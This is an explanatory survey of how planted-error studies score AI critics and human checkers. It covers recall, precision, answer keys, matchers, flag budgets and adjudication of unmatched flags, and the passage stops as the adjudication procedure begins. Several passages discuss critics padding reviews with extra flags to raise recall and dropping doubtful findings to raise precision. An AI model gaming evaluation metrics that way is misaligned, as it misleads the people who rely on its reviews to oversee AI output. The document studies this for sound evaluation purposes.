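# Scoring real but unplanted flaws in planted-error studies

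## How planted-error studies work and why critics find other flaws

A planted-error study measures how well a reviewer finds mistakes. The experimenter inserts errors into a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a scientific paper, records what and where each error is, and then counts how many the reviewer reports. The reviewer may be a person or a critic, meaning a language model that reads the work and lists its problems. Researchers use the method to test both critics and the people who check the output of AI systems.

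Planted-error studies give a clear count of the planted errors that a reviewer caught and missed, but no such count for the reviewer's other reports. There are usually many of these, because real work by people or models has flaws of its own. Researchers have to decide whether to score a report of such a flaw as a success, a failure or neither.

### Why researchers plant errors

People who check AI output miss flaws, and are often confident when they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 participants worked on short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that the basic checks participants had to run before handing the code over did not catch. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. After 34 of the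 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Without a planted defect, nobody could have counted those failures. Participants may report that all is well whether their code is sound or broken, and only someone who already knows where the defect is can tell which. Knowing the defect also let the researchers see where the checking failed. Participants went beyond the mandatory check in 65 of the 71 attempts, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of them on one task and 75% on another.

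A known error also gives raters a fixed standard for judging critics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into model-written code because raters may struggle to verify a critic's obscure claims and may not notice what the critic left out. Their raters agreed with one another more often on whether a critique had caught the specified bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Raters need this standard more as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler, and so harder to spot for the people whose ratings help to train it.

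### The design, step by step

The experimenter first chooses the base material, which is the code, proof or paper before errors are planted in it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten open-access psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. All 30 appeared after every tested model's knowledge cut-off, so the originals could not have been in any critic's training data. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by a language model for the study.

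Researchers then plant the errors and list them in an answer key, which they use to score flags. Song's key records each error's location, type and severity, the original and altered text, a description and the correct answer. Good errors are hard to make. The errors in Litvak's first batch were so basic that the models found them easily, and the later batches used deletions as well as alterations. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how a paper had calculated its key measure. Zubeldia and colleagues had a language model propose each edit and discarded any that failed an automatic check. They put no more than four errors into any one copy of a paper, because a paper crowded with errors would not look like a real one.

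The reviewers then read the altered copy, without seeing the original or the answer key, and return their flags. A flag is one claim that something specific is wrong, and a review may contain dozens.

The next step is matching, which means deciding whether a flag describes an error on the answer key. Song uses a points formula. A flag earns three points if it names the same line as the planted error, up to four for sharing key words with the answer key's entry, and one for giving the right type of error. It needs at least two points to match. Song concedes that a flag can therefore count as a catch if it names the right line but describes a different problem. Other studies use language models as judges. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, three models from three companies vote on each planted error, and they agreed unanimously in the first round on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. *Benchmarking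 Agentic Review Systems* (2026) combines two filters, the first of which requires the critic's comment to quote a passage close to the altered text.

Scoring comes last. A planted error that some flag matches is a hit, and a planted error that no flag matches is a miss. A false alarm is a flag that reports an error where there is none. From these counts come two ratios:

- Recall = errors caught ÷ errors present, or hits ÷ (hits + misses).
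- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags.

A critic's recall is the share of the errors present that it catches, and its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. Measuring either one requires knowing which errors are present. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, defines recall as the share of *all* actual mistakes in a paper that its checker detects. No one has a complete list of those, so the researchers measured recall on 90 mistakes they had injected. This gives planted recall, the share of planted errors caught. Litvak's best system, for example, caught 71 of 100 planted errors.

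### One function with two errors

A short program shows where the trouble starts. McAleese and colleagues print a function that ChatGPT wrote in answer to a simple request: open the file at a given path, but refuse any file outside the folder `/safedir`. Reduced to its core, and with new names, it looks like this:

```python
def open_safe_file(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
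        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path, "r")
```

The third line tests whether the path begins with the characters `/safedir`, which does not establish which folder the file is in. The function therefore opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, even though that file is in a different folder. The model introduced this security flaw by mistake while writing the code, so it is an unplanted flaw, meaning a real one already in the base material.

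Suppose now that an experimenter takes this function as base material and plants an error by changing `"r"` (read) to `"w"` (write) in the last line. Python empties an existing file when it opens it in that mode, so the altered function destroys the contents of every file it fetches. The answer key has one entry. A critic reviews the altered function and returns four flags:

1. The last line opens the file for writing, which erases what was in it.
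2. The `startswith` test lets through paths in folders whose names merely begin with `/safedir`.
3. The folder name should be a named constant and not text inside the condition.
4. A caller can escape the folder with a path such as `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where `..` means "go up one level".

Flag 1 describes the planted error, and Flag 2 describes the unplanted flaw. Flag 3 is a nitpick because its advice is sound but too minor to matter. Flag 4 is spurious because the function's second line has already resolved the `..`, turning the path into `/etc/passwd`, which the check refuses.

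Against the answer key alone, this review has one hit and three unmatched flags, which correspond to no planted error. Planted recall is one out of one. Strict precision, the share of flags that match a planted error, is one in four. Verified precision, the share of flags that identify real flaws, planted or not, is two in four, or three in four if the study counts a nitpick as real. A reader who saw only strict precision would think the critic was noisy, although it found a serious security hole that the experimenter had not recorded.

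### Why the problem grows with real material

Published papers and working code contain far more for a critic to find than five lines of Python. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 planted errors. Unless many comments described the same planted error, about 600 of them matched no planted error. Litvak had not assessed the papers' own flaws, so nobody knows how many of those comments were right.

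Some of these flags are probably right. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second review using the critique found one that substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Lists of flaws that experts compile by hand are also incomplete. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeReviewBench* that each new pass over the same 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. Their benchmark uses natural bugs rather than planted ones, but planted-error studies take their base material from similar sources, and experimenters rarely examine it as many times.

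Not every unmatched flag is a real flaw, however. Litvak saw that systems that caught more planted errors also tended to make more comments overall. McAleese and colleagues likewise found that models that invented more bugs were more likely to catch the inserted ones. A critic that reports everything it can will catch more planted errors and also report more unplanted flaws, nitpicks and spurious claims, and the number of unmatched flags does not show how many there are of each.

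Running the critic on a clean copy, meaning one with no planted errors, does not solve the problem, because that copy can still have flaws of its own. The original `open_safe_file`, for example, still has its `startswith` flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore examine the flags that critics raise on their clean copies and sort them into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases.

Studies handle unmatched flags by one of four rules. The harshest counts every unmatched flag as a false alarm, as Song does even when a flag correctly identifies a defect that was there before the planting. Litvak's choice was to leave unmatched flags unscored and report recall alone. A third approach, known as adjudication, checks each unmatched flag after the review and credits the real ones. The remaining option enlarges the answer key, so that a flaw which critics find and checkers confirm joins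 the list against which the study scores every critic. Applied to the four flags on the file function, the rules give these results:

| Flag | Count as false alarm | Leave unscored | Check and credit | Enlarge the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write mode erases the file (planted) | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 2. `startswith` test (unplanted flaw) | False alarm | No effect | Credited as real | Joins the key, then a hit |
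| 3. Named constant (nitpick) | False alarm | No effect | Depends on how the study treats nitpicks | Depends on how the study treats nitpicks |
| 4. Escape through `..` (spurious) | False alarm | No effect | False alarm | Stays off the key; false alarm |

The rules agree only on flag 1. Adding the `startswith` flaw to the key also gives a new miss to every critic that never mentioned it.

### Single flags and whole-item verdicts

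Many studies score yes-or-no verdicts on whole items instead of individual flags. The critic decides, for example, whether a function contains an error or whether a project should accept a change. The experimenter mixes items that contain a planted error with control items that do not. A "flawed" verdict counts as a hit on a planted item and as a false alarm on a control.

Item-level scoring lets a study report a false-alarm rate, the share of controls that the reviewer wrongly rejects, because the number of controls is fixed. Single flags have no equivalent rate, since nobody can count all the claims that a critic could have made about a function but did not. Flag-level studies therefore report precision instead.

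The drawback is that a bare verdict doesn't include the critic's reasons, so unplanted flaws can distort the score in two directions. A critic that rejects the altered file function solely because of `startswith` is credited with a hit even though it didn't notice the planted error. If it rejects the unaltered function for the same sound reason, that counts as a false alarm.

A study can check how often each distortion occurs if it keeps the reviewer's stated reasons. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested its code checks on 65 planted defects and 69 control changes. One of the pipeline's reviewers, the "co-lead", gave reasons for rejecting 46 of the defects. A language model read those reasons and found that the co-lead had named the planted defect in 44 cases, so hits for the wrong reason were rare. In all 113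 rejections of controls that the benchmark counted as false, the reviewing models judged the accompanying tests inadequate, and most of their objections identified real weaknesses in the tests or the code.

Items that pass a test suite can also contain flaws. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) re-examined 150 programs that had passed their hidden tests, and its automated reviewer flagged 20 of them. The researchers extracted the inputs named in the flags and ran the flagged programs on them alongside reference solutions. Two programs gave a different answer from the reference on an input the tests had not covered, nine gave the same answer, and nine flags yielded no usable input. The study does not label any of the 20 flags a true positive or a false alarm, because the reference may go beyond what the specification requires and a flag may be right about something other than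 the input it names.

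## Counting every unmatched flag as a false alarm

The strictest scoring rule treats the answer key as a complete list of flaws, so the critic that pointed out the `startswith` flaw in the file function loses precision. Researchers have practical reasons for scoring this way, even though it looks perverse.

### The case for the rule

The experimenter sets the answer key before any reviewer starts. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested AI code review on eight files with planted defects and kept clean versions for comparison. The key comes from the differences between the versions, so nothing a reviewer writes can influence it. When Kwon rebuilt the key from those differences alone and rescored 72 reviews, no verdict on whether a review had found the planted defect changed. Kwon had already seen the first results, so the check was not blind, and one of the eight files had no clean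 version.

The rule also saves time. In Song's experiment, reviewers produced more than 3,000 flags that matched no planted error. A script scored them immediately, whereas a person who spent ten minutes on each would need over 500 hours. The rule always gives the same flags the same score, so Song could recompute every figure after an audit of the records.

The rule also keeps scorers from making judgment calls after the reviews are in. A scorer who checked unmatched flags would have to decide whether an obscure complaint is sound, and might be more lenient with a critic that writes persuasively. A fixed key applies the same test to every critic and penalizes those that pad their reviews with guesses.

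This rule also penalizes honest reports of real but unplanted flaws. Kwon points out that a review system can raise its precision by dropping findings that look doubtful, and that the precision figure will not show how many of them were real. Planted recall measures part of this loss, since dropping a flag about a planted error produces a miss. But dropping a flag about an unplanted flaw raises a critic's precision without any penalty.

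### Song's 900 reviews

Song wanted to know when a second review by a different model helps. Each of the 30 pieces of work, all in Korean, had five planted errors: a factual error, an internal contradiction, a failure to allow for real operating conditions, a gap in recovery from failures and a missing function. Of the 150 errors, 30 were critical, 60 major and 60 minor. The model that wrote the work, Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs, also planted the errors.

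Song tested ten review conditions. In four, the writer model reviewed its own work: in a new session, in the conversation that had produced the work, in a second pass within that conversation, and as a sub-agent that also saw the original request. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request. Each piece was reviewed three times in every condition, for a total of 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and a run of 30 sessions that might not have been unedited model output, which left 856.

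The table gives the main results as percentages. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only when both are high. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the F1 column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Reviewer | What it read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
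| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Writer model, new session | Work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Writer model, same conversation | Work and earlier conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and request | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Writer model, second pass | Work and earlier conversation | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Precision was between 21% and 35% in all ten conditions, which would mean that at least 65% of a typical review's flags were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest precision and the lowest recall. Only the second pass had a significantly different F1 from the writer model in a new session.

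Song's clearest finding is about recall only, so the false-alarm rule does not affect it. In the first run, one new-session review by the writer model plus one by GPT-5.4 matched 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by the writer model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models.

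The advice to prefer the writer model for reviewing code rests on precision. On the ten pieces of code, GPT-5.4 with the request caught slightly more planted errors than the writer model in a new session (40.0% against 36.7%). But its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%), so the writer model had the higher F1. If GPT-5.4's additional unmatched flags pointed to real flaws in the code, the advice could be wrong.

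Song's earlier paper on the same 30 pieces, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reports an average of 5.5 flags per piece on the model's second pass, 4.4 of them unmatched, and concludes that the model was producing "more noise, not more signal". But the prompt had asked the model to focus on parts it had not mentioned the first time. A model following this instruction could match fewer planted errors and report more unplanted flaws even if every flag were correct.

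### How the matcher scores a flag

This rule depends on the matcher, since any flag that fails to match counts as the reviewer's error. Song's script compares each flag with every planted error in the same piece of work. It gives 3 points for the right line or 1 for a line no more than five away, up to 4 for shared keywords, and 1 for the right error type. The keyword score is 4 times the share of the answer key's keywords that appear in the flag's description. Those keywords are the words of three or more characters in the key's description of the error, the altered text and the correct answer.

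The script assigns the flag to the planted error with the highest total, if that total is at least 2.0. Each planted error can earn credit only once per review.

A flag can match a planted error even if it describes a different problem and names the wrong line. A nearby line and the right type together score 2.0, which is just enough for a match, even if the flag shares no words with the key.

In the file function, for example, the planted error is on line 5 and the `startswith` flaw is on line 3. Suppose a critic reports only the `startswith` flaw, in words that do not appear in the key. The flag gets 1 point for being two lines from the planted error. If the critic chooses the type recorded for the planted error, the flag reaches 2.0 and counts as catching an error that the critic did not report. With any other type, the flag stays at 1 point and counts as a false alarm. The same correct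 flag therefore gives a planted recall of either 100% or 0%, depending on the type chosen.

The threshold needs exact wording. Song's October paper requires a score of at least 2.0, whereas *Cross-Context Review* requires a score above 2.0, so a flag scoring exactly 2.0 would be a hit under the first rule but a false alarm under the second. The two papers also describe the keyword measure differently.

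The matcher may also be less accurate for some reviewers than for others. The key is in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in the writer model's first new-session run are in English, so a correct description could share few words with the key. That run still had the highest F1 of the three runs in its condition, so the handicap may be small, but Song did not measure it or check the matches by hand.

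### What the false alarms might be

Song acknowledges that some of the false positives may be real defects and that nobody checked them by hand. Nobody had checked the 30 pieces for unplanted flaws either.

The reviewers labelled 12.9% of the cross-model false positives Critical and 41.8% Major, a total of 54.7%, or nearly 1,100 of 1,988 flags. They gave one of these labels to 70.0% of the cross-model flags that matched a planted error. In reviews by the writer model, 28.2% of false positives were labelled Critical or Major. These figures make it hard to dismiss the unmatched flags as nitpicks, but they do not show that the flags were right, because a reviewer can label an imaginary flaw Critical.

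Some unmatched flags probably were false alarms. Song used keywords to find flags that seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and these made up 187 of 1,995 cross-model false positives (9.4%). Most of the 187 claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Nobody validated this sorting, and it does not show whether the other 90.6% identified real flaws.

Kwon used the key only to decide whether a review had found the planted defect, and had a language model judge separately whether each claim was real. In one version of the review system, that model rejected none of 178 claims. Under Song's rule, any of those claims that fell outside the key would have counted as false alarms.

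### Step labels in maths benchmarks

Benchmarks for critics of mathematical reasoning often apply the same rule to individual steps. They divide each solution into numbered steps, with an answer key that records which are wrong. They then score the critic on whether its judgments match the key, usually without requiring reasons.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern with 3,400 solutions written by language models. Any errors are the models' own, not planted. A critic must name the earliest wrong step or declare all steps correct, so it cannot report a second error. If the key gives step 2 and the critic names a real error at step 5, the critic fails the whole item.

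Asking only about the earliest error makes the question clearer. If a solution wrongly finds that x = 2 when x is 3, the later algebra may be valid but useless, and experts can disagree about whether those steps are "wrong". The answer key can still be mistaken, though. Zheng and colleagues used annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and kept a solution only if three of at most five agreed, so they discarded about 30%. On the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the solutions that ended up labelled as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some labels may still be inaccurate. If the annotators missed the earliest error, a critic that finds it is marked down.

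*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than the cross-model experiment, used planted errors. The team had GPT-4o add mistakes to solutions that an existing dataset listed as completely correct, which gave 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked 10% of the problems and judged just over 92% of the alterations to be correct and reasonable.

PRMBench scores every step as a yes-or-no question, so a critic that finds a real error at a step labelled correct loses a mark, even if it also catches the planted error. GPT-4o rejected 17.1% of the steps labelled correct. The step scores come without reasons, so they don't show how many of those rejections were justified.

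In one of the benchmark's worked examples, the solution calculates a product of cosines. The key marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong because they use an irrelevant formula and then assert the answer, 1/8, without deriving it. Step 16 reads "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x", and the key marks it as correct. All four models whose scores Song and colleagues print rejected step 16 and lost a mark for it. GPT-4o agreed with the key on the other 15 steps. Step 16 is true, because 1/8 is the right value, but it relies on a step that the key marks as wrong, so rejecting it is at least defensible.

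Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) tests models on them and on MR-Ben, whose full version also requires the critic to explain and correct the error. The paper omits those two tasks and scores only the step number. A critic can then get credit for choosing the right place for the wrong reason, as with Song's line numbers.

### Is strict precision a safe lower bound?

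Defenders of the rule can accept that some unmatched flags are real flaws and still argue that strict precision is a conservative estimate. If the matched flags are correct and some unmatched ones are too, true precision must be higher than the strict figure.

The argument fails if some of the matched flags are spurious. Let F be the number of flags, M the number that match, S the number of matched flags that are spurious, and R the number of unmatched flags that are real. Then:

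- Strict precision = M ÷ F
- Verified precision = (M − S + R) ÷ F

Strict precision is a lower bound on verified precision only if R is at least as large as S. In the file function, the spurious flag about escaping through `..` also concerns the check on line 3, so with the right type label it can match the planted error two lines below. A critic that returned only this flag, with that label, would have a strict precision of 100% and a verified precision of zero.

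In Song's data, strict precision is probably a lower bound on verified precision. In the sessions whose flags Song could pair with severity labels, the cross-model reviewers had 771 matched flags and 1,988 unmatched ones. Even if a tenth of the matched flags were spurious, the bound would hold if at least about 4% of the unmatched flags were real. But the bound is loose, because pooled strict precision is 28%, and if every matched flag is sound, verified precision could be anywhere from 28% to 100%.

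A lower bound like this can show that a critic is precise enough for a purpose. If a team is willing to read three wrong flags for every right one, it needs a precision of at least 25%, which 28% satisfies. If it will accept only two, it needs 33%, and the result is inconclusive because the true figure may be well above 28%. Strict precision cannot prove that a critic is noisy, and it cannot safely rank two critics, since one may report more unplanted flaws than the other.

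The bound is closer to the truth when the base material has few flaws of its own, which checking only the final answers does not ensure. Among model-written solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for their hardest set. An experimenter who planted errors in the grade-school solutions would distort the score only slightly by counting unmatched flags as false alarms. In the hardest set, about half the solutions would already contain an error that a good critic should report.

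## Leaving unmatched flags unscored and reporting recall alone

An experimenter can instead leave unmatched flags unjudged and report only recall on the planted errors. Reporting an unplanted flaw then neither raises nor lowers a critic's score.

### The case for the rule

Experimenters can compute recall from the planted errors alone, which they know are real because they made them. Precision requires a verdict on every flag, including those on the rest of the material, where they don't know which flaws are real. In the file function, planted recall is one out of one whether the critic stops after the write-mode error or also raises its three other flags. The score means the same thing however many flaws the original had.

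Litvak left unmatched flags unscored and reported only recall on his psychology benchmark. He planted ten errors in each paper, drawn from 62 categories of error found in experimental psychology papers. A language model then judged whether any of a system's findings corresponded precisely to a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked a few of its judgments. He writes that "Recall is now measurable; precision is not", because measuring precision would require experts to verify each flagged issue by hand.

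| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink (commercial reviewer) | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
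| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial reviewer) | 30 | 125 |

Litvak warns against reading anything into a gap of a few errors between systems. His most useful result depends neither on the ranking nor on whether the unmatched findings are correct. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. From one paper, for example, he deleted the pre-registration disclosures and the statement that the researchers had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence.

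Another argument for the rule comes from code review, where nobody can list every valid comment in advance. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether an AI reviewer finds more problems if it can read a coding agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, commands and test results. They collected 339 solutions that coding agents had written for 113 programming tasks. To make the answer key, a language model compared each solution with the task's reference solution and wrote comments on the problems it found, 882 in all. Nobody planted the errors, but as in planted-error studies, a reviewer can find real problems that are missing from the key.

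Reviewers that saw only the finished changes and the surrounding code matched 23.0% of the key on average. Access to the full trajectory raised this to 25.9%. The best method, in which the reviewer first turned the trajectory into a list of questions linked to evidence, reached 30.4%.

Luo and colleagues do not report precision. They argue that counting unmatched comments as false positives would give a misleading figure, because the reference solution may be only one of several valid designs and comparing against it won't reveal every defect. They accept that their results do not measure how noisy the reviewers were. When they tested their method on 100 pull requests that people had already reviewed, it recovered about 81% of the human comments, so an answer key made this way can omit valid concerns.

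### Recall rewards long reviews

The main objection is that an extra flag can raise a critic's recall but never lower it. A critic therefore scores best by listing every possible complaint, which would make the review useless to readers.

In Litvak's results, ranking the systems by number of findings gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the top two change places. A stronger model may find more of everything, so this does not prove that the longer reviews scored better because of their length. But a reader who sees only the recall column can't tell whether a system scored well because it was skilled or because it reported more findings. The same applies to the pooled score of 93. The eleven systems produced 3,641 findings, duplicates included, or about 364 per paper.

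*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compares reviewers that differ in how much they write. OpenAIReview, an open-source system, reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Using GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Reviewer3 caught 26.5%, and 'coarse, another open-source system, caught 20.7% with its best model.

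The researchers suggest that recall may undervalue Reviewer3 and 'coarse, because both return only the 5 to 10 comments they rank highest. The benchmark's design supports this suggestion. It has a median of 46 planted errors per paper, or about 15 per copy even if each of the three error families used on a paper gets its own copy. A system that makes ten comments on such a copy can catch at most two thirds of the errors, unless one comment covers several.

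This defence works better for Reviewer3 than for 'coarse. In a separate part of the study, on conference papers without planted errors, Reviewer3 averaged 7.4 comments per paper, while 'coarse averaged 18.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with which it had its best recall on planted errors.

The researchers attribute OpenAIReview's advantage over a single prompt mainly to its longer reviews, citing 19 comments per paper against 3.7. The averages come from different models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they overstate the effect. With GPT-5.5 for both methods, on the weaker of the conference papers, the averages were 22.2 and 7.3, which is still about three times as many comments.

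Longer reviews have a drawback that recall does not measure. The researchers also ran OpenAIReview as a public website, where users cast 407 votes in favour of comments and 283 against. A language model sorted the downvoted comments by likely reason and classed 38.5% as false positives, 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed, 17.3% as trivial nitpicks and 15.2% as unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these shares do not give a false-alarm rate. But they do explain why the researchers call precision the more pressing limitation in actual use, although their benchmark measures only recall.

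### Human reviewers under the same score

Recall can undervalue human reviewers too. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. Such results don't show whether the reviewers' other criticisms were sound.

People also tend to criticise different things than AI systems do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compares official human reviews of 70 conference papers with the output of three AI systems. The human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. They raised about nine such concerns per paper that no AI system mentioned.

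The benchmark's planted errors are altered formulas, false claims, broken reasoning and faulty experimental analysis, so a reviewer who correctly objects that a paper repeats earlier work would get no credit for it. Planted recall can still be a fair measure of error detection, but it is a poor measure of a whole review, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Reporting the number of flags alongside recall

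Publishing the number of flags next to recall is a simple safeguard against padding. Luo and colleagues do this, and their counts suggest that longer reviews do not explain their gains. Across six combinations of coding model and review tool, reviewers that saw only the code made a total of 1,945 comments and matched 428 entries in the key, counting an entry once for each review tool that found it. Reviewers that could also read the coding agent's messages made 1,890 comments and matched 545 entries.

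Another group first inspected the code and then used the trajectory to challenge their own assessment. They wrote the most comments, 2,145, but matched only 505 entries. Access to the agent's messages therefore helped reviewers find more of the known problems without giving developers more to read.

Counts are harder to interpret when the critic with higher recall also writes more, as in most of Litvak's comparisons. Recall doesn't show whether four extra catches justify a hundred extra findings.

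### A fixed budget of flags

A stricter safeguard is to limit the number of flags that count. In FLAWS, a benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, Xi and colleagues allow each critic at most ten flags and require it to list the most serious first.

The study starts with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro lists a paper's main claims, then alters one or more passages for each claim so that the paper no longer supports it. For example, one paper is about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's submissions. In the original, bidding to review a paper doubles the score used to assign it. In the altered version, bidding adds only 0.1 to the score, which is too little to explain the colluders' reported success.

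Automatic filters then remove errors that are invalid or too easy. In the last filter, a fresh copy of the model that planted the error is told that the paper contains an error and reads it. The researchers discard any planted error that this copy finds. They also drop papers that no longer compile. Only 468 of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 1,287 of Gemini's 4,025 survived. Keeping one error per paper from each model's set left 713 test cases. Human annotators judged 110 of a sample of 118 errors to be valid.

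The critic reads the altered paper as a PDF and returns its excerpts. To stop it from quoting whole pages, Xi and colleagues limit each excerpt to the length of the longest one in the answer key. The key holds the altered passages and any others that the change made wrong. An excerpt matches if it passes either of two tests:

- **Word overlap.** The program counts the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one text into the other. Similarity is 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text, and it must exceed 0.5. The program also compares runs of whole sentences, so a critic can match by quoting part of a passage.
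- **Model judgment.** A language model decides whether the two texts are the same excerpt from the paper.

Under its instructions, the judge must not consider whether a flagged error is real, so it gives no verdict on unmatched excerpts. The score is the share of papers in which at least one excerpt matches. The automatic scoring differed from the human annotators' judgment in only 7 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other. But like Song's points for line numbers, it doesn't take the critic's explanation into account.

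The table shows the percentage of planted errors found when only the first one, three or ten excerpts count. The last column gives the average number of excerpts each model returned.

| Critic | First excerpt | First three | First ten | Excerpts returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4.8 |
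| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 3.8 |

With a limit of three excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds nearly as many errors as DeepSeek. With a limit of ten, DeepSeek finds almost twice as many, but it also returns twice as many excerpts. Critics can return fewer than ten, so the top-ten score still favours those that return more. The top-three score is a fairer test of how well they choose excerpts.

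The figures include cases in which GPT-5 or Gemini reviewed errors it had planted itself, after the filter had removed the errors it could find. Xi and colleagues excluded these cases when they fitted a statistical model to rank the critics across all budgets from one to ten. GPT-5 still came first and Gemini last.

A budget has its own drawback, because unplanted flaws can push planted ones off the list. Suppose a paper has *u* unplanted flaws that are more serious than the planted error. A perfect critic would rank the planted error in place *u* + 1, so with a budget of *k* flags it would score a hit only if *u* is less than *k*. If only the first flag counts, a perfect critic would score a miss whenever the paper has one such flaw. Without a budget, that flaw would not lower its score.

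Xi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could lose credit for finding a genuine mistake. They chose peer-reviewed papers to make this less likely, but it may still happen. On the collusion paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both listed the same unaltered passage first. It explains that one dataset did not record who wrote each paper, so the original researchers assigned authors at random from the reviewers with conflicts of interest. Nobody assessed whether this was a serious weakness. Grok 4 quoted the altered formula in sixth place, so it scored a hit with a budget of ten and a miss with a budget of three. Gemini returned four excerpts and did not mention the formula.

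A smaller budget limits padding but makes this kind of crowding more likely. Reporting recall at several budgets, as Xi and colleagues do, shows how much a critic's score depends on the budget.

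## Checking each unmatched flag and crediting the real ones

Adjudication credits a critic for any unmatched flag that proves correct, such as the one about the `startswith` flaw in the file function.

### The case for the rule

People use critics to find flaws, and a flaw does the same harm whether or not it was planted. Anyone who deploys `open_safe_file` exposes the files in `/safedir_old`, so a critic that reports the problem has done what it was meant to do. On this view, a flag should be judged by whether it is true. The answer key is still useful because it shows which planted errors the critic missed.

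*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to code review. Many benchmarks compare an AI reviewer's comments with those that people wrote before a project accepted a change. The AI loses marks for finding a bug that those people overlooked, so the scores "can artificially penalize valid review findings".

Adjudication also discourages padding, because the checkers reject wrong guesses, which lowers the critic's precision. Planted recall stays the same because a credited flaw is not added to the answer key, so a critic that never mentions the `startswith` test is not penalized.

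Checking all of Song's unmatched flags would take over 500 hours, but a study can check a random sample instead. Checking 100 flags at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. If 84 of them are real, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

### The procedure

Published studies differ in which of the following steps they take.

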